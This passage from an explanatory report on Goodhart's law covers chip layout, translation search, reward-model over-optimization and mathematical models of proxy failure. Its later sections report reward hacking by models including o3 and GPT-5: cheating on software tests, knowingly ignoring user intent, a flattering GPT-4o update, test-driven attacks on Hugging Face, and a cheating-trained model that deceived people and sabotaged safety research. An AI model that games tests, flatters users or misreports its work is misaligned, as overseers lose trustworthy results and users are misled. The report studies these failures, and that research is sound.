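| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

This is an extreme case. When Cheng and colleagues implemented the same circuit in a 7-nanometer technology, annealing again had the best proxy cost, and its timing was third best of six. But across the nine cases, the human experts had the best total timing in six, counting one tie, even though annealing and AlphaChip had better proxy costs than the humans in all nine.

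### Physical links and past correlations

The rectangle estimate works well because wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, so no router can connect the pins with less wire than the rectangle's width plus its height. This is true of any layout, including ones nobody has tried, so an optimizer can't find an exception.

The link between total wire length and timing is looser. In ordinary human-made layouts, short wires and fast circuits may go together because careful placement produces both. A program that minimizes only total wire length can break this correlation by lengthening a few critical paths to shorten thousands of others. There are theorems about when such trade-offs ruin whatever a proxy leaves out.

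A proxy with a physical link to the goal should therefore survive stronger optimization than one that was only correlated with the goal in past designs. Drela's simulation solved the equations of airflow, which applied to every shape the program tried, but he still got a reversal because the proxy covered only one of the conditions that mattered. Drela thinks engineers need a lot of experience with similar problems to know the right objective and limits at the start.

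*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that the quality of a chip layout also depends on factors such as power delivery and how easily the wires can be routed, and favors learning the score from expert layouts. A learned score could cover goals that nobody has managed to write down. But it would rest on correlations in past designs, so it may be least reliable for layouts unlike any the experts made.

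## Machine translation under weak and exhaustive search

A machine translation model is also a learned score. It learns from millions of sentences that people have translated to assign a probability to every possible translation of a new sentence. A search program then looks for a translation with a high probability. The probability is a proxy for the true goal, which is a translation that is accurate and reads well.

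Researchers have kept such a model fixed and varied only how thoroughly the program searches, from a single candidate up to a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation. This makes translation an unusually well-controlled test of whether optimization strength alone can make a proxy fail.

### Beam search

The model builds a translation one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation y of a sentence x is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

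log P(y|x) = Σ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x)

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programs therefore take shortcuts. Greedy search picks the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial translations, and a wider beam, which keeps more of them, makes the search stronger. With a beam of 2, the program keeps the two most probable first tokens, extends each with every possible second token, keeps the two most probable results, and repeats the process.

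In older statistical translation systems, a wider beam typically improved the translations, with diminishing returns. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested whether this holds for neural networks, using systems that the University of Edinburgh had built for eight language pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. BLEU is crude, but it relies on a human translation that the search doesn't use.

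In almost all cases, translation quality rose and then fell as the beam widened. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech-to-English to about 30 for English-to-Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) describes the decline as widely observed, with beams wider than 5 already hurting quality.

### The most probable translation is often empty

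Stahlberg and Byrne used an exhaustive search, which is certain to find the most probable translation but is too slow for practical use. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a translation can only become less probable as it grows. Once a partial translation is less probable than the best complete one found so far, the program can discard it and every translation that begins with it.

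They ran this search on 2,169 sentences, translating from English into German. The model was a Transformer, the type of neural network used in today's large language models.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 29.3 | 102% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 100% | 57.7% | 0% |
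| Exhaustive | 2.1 | 6% | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation contained no words for about half the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Other networks had the same problem. The share of empty translations was 47.7% for an older recurrent network and 25.8% for a larger, highly optimized Transformer.

A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. Engineers who only widened the beam would have seen quality decline but would have had little reason to suspect that the most probable translation was so often empty.

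This happens because a translation's probability shrinks with every added word. Suppose a correct translation has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before it, and the probability of ending the sentence immediately is 0.1%. The full translation then has a probability of 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.013%, so the empty translation is more than seven times as probable.

With 30 tokens, the full translation would still have scored slightly higher than the empty one, which fits the finding that the problem is worst for long sentences. The other 99.9% of the probability is spread over an enormous number of translations that contain words, because there are many ways to say the same thing.

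Beam search avoids the empty translation mostly as a side effect of keeping few candidates. At the first step, at least ten opening words probably have a probability above 0.1%, so a beam of 10 drops the end marker and cannot recover the empty translation later. A wider beam is more likely to keep the empty translation, or one that stops too early.

The result is a reversal under this report's definitions. In this example, a program that sampled each token according to its probability, without searching, would return the empty translation once in a thousand tries, whereas exhaustive search returns it every time.

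### Correcting for length

The usual fix is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens. In the example, the full translation then scores −0.22 and the empty one −6.9, so the full one ranks higher. Koehn and Knowles found that this raised the best achievable quality in five of the eight language pairs. The best beam width moved to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths.

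Stahlberg and Byrne also tested the corrected score with exhaustive search, up to a limit on length. This search is slower, so they report results for 48% of the sentences, which were probably easier than average:

| Search | BLEU, plain probability | BLEU, corrected for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam of 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam of 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exhaustive | 27.2 | 36.4 |

They were disappointed that the corrected score never matched the 37.0 of ordinary beam search, and concluded that the correction doesn't fix the model's underlying problem. But I find the last column encouraging on whether proxies survive strong optimization, because a one-line correction reduced a collapse to a small shortfall even under the strongest possible search. Koehn and Knowles's results show that this doesn't hold for every system.

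Stahlberg and Byrne tried a cruder repair, banning translations shorter than a quarter of the original sentence, but it failed: many of the outputs were then only 30% to 50% as long as the original. When they forced exhaustive search to match the length of the beam search translation, it scored 37.0, the same as beam search. When they gave it the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9. Almost all of the damage therefore came from comparing translations of different lengths, since choosing the most probable translation of a given length did not lower the score.

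### Why narrow search worked

*If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (Meister, Cotterell and Vieira, 2020) argues that narrow beam search works because its own bias favors good text. According to the summary in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023), the argument starts from a linguistic hypothesis that people communicate best when they spread information evenly through a sentence. A word's information is its surprisal, −log P, so less probable words carry more. Meister et al. found a strong relationship between the BLEU scores of neural machine translations and how much their surprisal varied.

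A narrow beam may promote this evenness because it drops a partial translation as soon as one very surprising token puts it behind the other candidates, even if the later tokens would be predictable. An immediate end-of-sentence token is one example. On this view, the programs optimized probability plus a preference for evenness built into the search, and a stronger search removed that preference. The evidence is a correlation, however, so it doesn't establish that evenness makes the translations good.

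Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the most probable output is the wrong target. The most probable output can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Eikema and Aziz found that random samples from translation models were closer to human translations in length and word statistics than beam search outputs were. They consider the most probable translation "essentially arbitrary" because it has so little of the total probability.

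If they are right, the model's probabilities could be accurate and the search would still fail. Suppose one in a thousand sentences in the training data has a blank translation by mistake. A perfect model of that data would assign blank translations a probability of 0.1%, as in the example above. Some evidence suggests that bad data contributes. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) cites a finding that the decline with wide beams is partly due to training examples whose "translation" is a copy of the original.

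The two arguments are compatible, since one explains why narrow search succeeded and the other explains why exhaustive search failed. Both imply that probability worked as a proxy partly because the search was weak. Critics say the same about other successful proxies.

### Learned metrics as the new proxy

These models are now outdated. In the 2025 round of the yearly competition at WMT, the main conference on machine translation, all but one of the outside submissions used large language models (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

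Many recent systems generate several translations and choose among them with a second score, a form of best-of-n selection, which developers also use with reward models. Of the 36 teams, eleven used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others on average. Nine mentioned quality estimation, which predicts human ratings of a translation without using a human translation as a reference. Both methods often rely on learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings. Some teams also train their models directly on such metrics.

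The WMT organizers rank systems first by automatic metrics and later by human ratings. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) called the human ranking superior. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) also warned that the automatic ranking might favor systems that choose among candidates with these methods.

The 2025 results support the warning. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on two scores, one from a learned metric and one from a language-model judge. The automatic ranking, which used scores closely related to both, placed the system first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated, but human judges placed it first or tied for first in only two.

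The worst case was Egyptian Arabic, where human judges scored Shy-hunyuan-MT at 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 at 77.0. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and quality metrics typically don't measure whether the output is in the right language or dialect. Some systems with no special tuning did just as badly, so the tuning may not have caused the error, but the metrics didn't detect it.

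Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. It has only 7 billion parameters, and it won the category for small open models in ten language pairs. Nobody published human ratings of the untuned model, so we can't tell whether the tuning made it better or worse.

For another model, a rough comparison is possible. The organizers tested Cohere's Command A without special preparation, and a team entered a version called CommandA-WMT, which used preference training, reasoning and minimum Bayes risk decoding. In the automatic ranking, 1 is best:

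| Language pair | Automatic rank, before → after | Human score, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

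Both measures also improved slightly in the Korean and Maasai pairs, so the automatic rank improved in all eight pairs and the human score in six. For Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell sharply even though the automatic rank improved, probably because the tuned version wrote in the dialect less often. We can't attribute any of these changes to the metrics alone, because the team changed several things at once.

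Systems that use metrics to choose translations can still do well with human judges. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter model, used minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation. Human judges ranked it first for English-to-Chinese translation, ahead of Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, although its automatic rank was only 4.2.

### Language models as judges

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that no longer uses learned metrics to choose its translations. Two language models each write a translation and revise it seven times. A language model judge then compares the candidates in pairs, and the system chooses the one with the best record.

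To justify the change, Wu and colleagues used human ratings from WMT25 to test how well different scorers ranked eight randomly chosen translations of the same text. The best learned metric put 53% of pairs in the right order for English to Chinese and 54% for English to Russian, where guessing gives 50%. The judge they selected, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 61% and 65%, counting ties as half right.

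The metrics are probably better than they look, for two reasons. Some of the translations came from systems that had already optimized similar metrics, which leaves fewer differences for a metric to detect. The human ratings are also noisy. In the WMT25 evaluation, the correlation between different annotators' scores was only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.36 for English to Russian, so even a perfect metric would often fail to match the human ratings.

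The new judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is also a proxy. It generated half of the candidates in the final system, and a test on the previous year's translations can't show whether the model favors its own output.

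## Reward models and automatic tests for language models

Developers also use learned scores to train language models, and these scores can affect everything the model writes. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives any answer a single number, which is a proxy for what people would prefer.

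The simplest way to optimize this number is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Measuring over-optimization

Researchers had often noticed that too much optimization against a reward model made answers worse, but collecting enough human ratings to measure this carefully was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its score as the true goal, which they could then measure as often as they liked. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models, with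 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them to serve as proxies.

They measured optimization strength by the KL divergence between the original language model and the optimized one. If the original model gives an answer y with probability π₀(y) and the optimized one gives it with probability π(y), then

KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where the average is over the optimized model's answers. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If we discard every answer outside the best 1%, it is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

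With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under best-of-n selection closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here a determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and b how strongly the curve bends down. In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the results are:

| Answers compared (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
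| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

Over-optimization begins at about n = 150 answers, but reversal, where the selected answer is worse than an unselected one, begins only at about n = 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, so the last row is far outside the range anyone has checked.

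The fitted curve for reinforcement learning was slightly different, d(a − b log d). Under this formula, the true reward falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n selection. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n selection would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach the same divergence.

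Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, and it also reached a higher peak. Because a nat does not represent the same amount of useful optimization in both methods, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the strength of different methods.

They attribute the downward bend mainly to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers much longer than any that people compared. Noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution could explain the decline, but normally distributed noise, as in the restaurant example, could not.

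### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models had a smaller b. In the example above, halving b to 0.125 would double the peak reward and move the peak from 150 answers to 24 million, so a moderately better proxy can allow far more search before the reward starts to fall.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

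Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data at a larger scale. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters and labeled up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward each proxy achieved. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

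They also derived a limit on what any procedure can gain in a simplified model. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, and people have made M comparisons. With a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is small, more optimization can help. Once K exceeds the term that depends on the data, further optimization can't raise the limit and may lead to over-optimization. Doubling the limit set by the data requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to trillions.

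The experiments don't fully confirm this discouraging rate. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of the logarithm, and it would require only squaring the amount of data. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm.

### Accurate judges that train worse models

Many developers now use language models as judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such judges on creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit users' votes for stories, labeled the training data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges then compared pairs of new stories by a language model, which learned from their verdicts.

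Larger judges again produced better results. Among judges that give a verdict directly, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised a 4-billion-parameter model's peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719 Elo points. By the formula used in chess, the gold judge would prefer the higher-rated model's stories to the other's about 79% of the time.

Other judges wrote out their reasoning before judging. They agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human stories but produced lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

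In one of these runs, the language model's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a model trained with an untuned judge was at 542, even though that judge had agreed with the gold judge on only about 60% of the human stories, compared with 83% for the tuned judge. A judge's accuracy on a fixed dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will hold up under optimization. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are about equally robust.

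The two studies also differ on whether a larger language model over-optimizes sooner. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Raychev and colleagues found that, with the reasoning judges, a 4-billion-parameter model peaked around training step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter model around step 130, though the larger model reached a higher peak. With the other judges, larger models got better ratings.

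The main weakness of these experiments is that the gold judge is itself a proxy. In one highly rated set of stories, 94% began with the same line, which a reader might not mind in one story but would mind in ten. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the higher-rated kind in 42 of 80 cases, little better than chance.

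Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are treated as the true goal.

### Reward models in routine use

Developers nevertheless use reward models routinely, and human raters often judge the results to be good. OpenAI applied best-of-n selection to WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of four answers significantly increased human preference for the output, and choosing the best of 64 worked better than reinforcement learning.

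They usually limit how far the language model can drift. The standard method is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

(reward-model score) − λ · KL

With λ = 0.1, a change that adds 2 points to the score but 30 nats to the KL divergence is not worth making, because the penalty grows by 3 points. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes this penalty as widely used and quite effective, though it also limits how much the model can improve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It prevented over-optimization but did not raise the true reward available at a given KL divergence.

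As the language model changes, it writes answers unlike those in the old comparisons, so developers also ask people to compare the new answers and then retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total drift into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add b · d · log k to the final true reward. Returns diminish, since going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work in which retraining slowed over-optimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

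A larger reward model can sometimes limit how much a language model lengthens its answers to raise its score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters in an otherwise identical training procedure. Training with the smallest tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with the largest kept answer length much more stable and produced about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition.

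Developers who use these measures still need to check the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises evaluating the final system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

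OpenAI had added a second reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A thumbs-up measures whether a user likes an answer at that moment, and people often like to hear that they are right. It may therefore be no closer to the true goal than a reward model's prediction, even though it comes from a real user.

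OpenAI's ground-truth checks also failed to catch the problem. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that neither the usual evaluations nor small user tests revealed it. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were positive.

OpenAI judged the update worse than the version it replaced, so the update counts as a reversal if that version is the starting point. OpenAI corrected it fairly quickly, but only after it had reached the public.

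A reward model's flaws can take longer to correct when the language model's outputs become training data. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The language model learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of its answers to train later models, and the habit spread.

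### Automatic tests as the proxy

Some tasks don't need a reward model. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run software through a set of tests. Developers use the pass or fail result as the reward. This training is an important part of building reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Flattery has no effect on an automatic check, and a correct final answer to a hard mathematics problem is usually good evidence of correct work. Software tests are a weaker proxy because they cover only some of the situations a program will face, and a language model may be able to read or change the tests. The kernel-writing systems that achieved fake speed-ups are one example.

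Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such flaws to get a high score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's main collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a smaller collection of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks partly because it could see the entire scoring program.

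Misunderstanding what the user wants does not explain all of this behavior. After one cheating attempt, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, 16 of 20 when METR asked it not to cheat, and 14 of 20 when METR asked it not to "reward hack". METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, although they could earn more money with a better score.

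### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts cheating more cleanly by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. A program that follows the instructions must fail the altered tests, so every pass is a case of cheating.

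GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, which involves fixing bugs in large software projects, but on only 2.9% in a similar set based on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. These rates don't measure how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, because no task in either set could be passed honestly.

Zhong and colleagues also increased the optimization pressure by allowing up to ten submissions per task, with feedback on failed tests. The average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on one impossible version of the tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

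Unlike METR, they found that instructions could greatly reduce cheating. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated on 92% with a loose prompt, but on only 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated on 33%. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, giving the model a way to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. METR's short instructions may have been less effective because they only prohibited cheating, while the more successful ones gave the model something else to do when a test seemed wrong.

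Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored most of their honest performance and prevented some kinds of cheating.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Hugging Face

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

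| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, whereas counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

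By the lowest estimate, which counts every detected attempt at cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. OpenAI probably trained it largely on automatically checked tasks. If so, these tasks produced a lot of real skill along with the cheating, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of the skill came from that training.

Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also attacked several other targets, apparently to cheat on the test.

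### Repairing the scorer

When developers detect cheating, they can penalize the model or fix the flaw it exploited. METR considers fixing the flaw more robust. A penalty for detected cheating makes the detector part of the proxy, so training rewards both honest work and cheating that the detector misses.

The language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the large software projects. As programs get longer, checking them may become harder than writing them.

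Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Rogero describes an experiment by Anthropic in which a model that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable reduced these side effects. Researchers don't fully understand why, and later work has found gaps in the method.

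### Whether cheating grows with capability

Several results suggest that more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that this generally held on their versions of SWE-bench, where GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, cheated most often. Rogero cites a similar finding from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Cursor also had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a newer version of SWE-bench, which classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out.

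Other results show the opposite. Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one in Zhong and colleagues' tests, and OpenAI's GPT models were an exception to Cursor's trend. According to Rogero, more capable models cheated less on a benchmark called SpecBench. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, reports that the rate of reward hacking fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion in its cleanest setting. But with a poorer reward, training pushed even the largest model in the wrong direction.

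These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers also change how they train each new model. The decline among Claude models may result from Anthropic's efforts to prevent cheating. A lower measured rate could also mean that a model cheats in ways that are harder to detect.

There is more agreement that the cheating has become more sophisticated. Early systems found exploits by accident, but the written reasoning of recent models often includes a stated intention to fool the scorer.

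Capability probably has two opposite effects on how often a model cheats. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating, but it can also find more flaws in the scorer. Which effect is larger would then depend on how hard the task is for that model. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that fits this explanation. Models that didn't cheat on its standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

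## Mathematical conditions under which a proxy holds

In the cases so far, people learned whether a proxy would hold by optimizing it and looking at the result. Several researchers have tried to predict this with mathematical models. Some model the proxy as the goal plus an error, and others as a list of good things with some items missing. One group generated thousands of small artificial environments and counted how often optimization went wrong.

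### Errors that are independent of the goal

In the simplest model, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true goal and X is the error. Optimizing means keeping only the options with U above a threshold, and stronger optimization means a higher threshold.

If V and X are independent standard normal variables, as in the restaurant example, the expected value of the goal is half the score, so harder selection always increases it.

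Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal, as long as the two are jointly normal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal of options that score above a high threshold m is about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and the goal. In this model, if the two are positively correlated before optimization, optimizing the proxy therefore helps at any strength, although the proxy becomes a poor measure of the goal. When the goal and the proxy's error are independent standard normals, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.13 among those that score above 10. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the expected goal among those high-scoring options is still above 5.

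The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In a hypothetical example, the goal's value follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer measures it exactly for 999 options in 1,000. The scorer's error on the remaining option exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1.

| Minimum score | Options that reach it | Expected goal | Expected goal if the scorer never erred |
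| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 43 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 660 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 8,900 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1 in 33,000 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 97,000 | 0.2 | 10.1 |

Only about one option in a billion has a goal value above 6, but one in 36,000 has an error above 6, so almost every option with a proxy score above 6 is an ordinary option with a large error. The AI CUDA Engineer's fake speed-ups followed a similar pattern.

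*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result for proxies whose error is independent of the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, the goal's expected value returns to its unoptimized average as the threshold on the proxy rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without bound.

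The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the result. An option with a higher goal value needs a smaller error to reach the proxy threshold, so selection never favors worse options over better ones. Independent error can therefore cause over-optimization and eliminate all the gain from selection, but it can't make the expected goal value lower than it would be without selection.

How soon the decline begins depends on the goal's tail as well as the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze a goal between 0 and 1 with a power-law error, which has a heavy tail like the one in the table. They suggest that the decline can start once the selected share of options is smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By this rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting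 less than the top 49% of options, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures depend on the goal being bounded. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail thinner than the error's, the decline came much later. With a ratio of 1/256, it began only at about the top one in four million. A correlation measured across ordinary options is therefore weak evidence of how much optimization a proxy can withstand.

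### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. A reward model that overrates flattery makes larger errors on flattering answers, and those answers are often worse.

Kwa and colleagues show that the good results are fragile, using an example in which reducing the error makes the proxy worse. The goal is standard normal, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy score is their sum. If the two are independent, the expected goal is a fifth of the score, so it grows without bound as the score rises. If the error is then removed from every option whose goal is outside the range from −1 to 1, the best options can score highly only by having a high goal value, while options inside the range can still score highly through error. At very high thresholds, nearly all the options that pass come from inside the range, so the expected goal no longer grows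 without bound. The paper gives its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because options near the top of the range need the least error to pass.

Dependence can also produce a true reversal. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is always positive and averages 1, and worse options tend to have larger errors. The expected goal of options that score above m is then about

(η/m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and b = 3, options that score above 100 have an expected goal of about 0.0001. With b = 4 the tail is lighter, but the expected goal is only about 0.000001. In this example the lighter tail does more damage, which is the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

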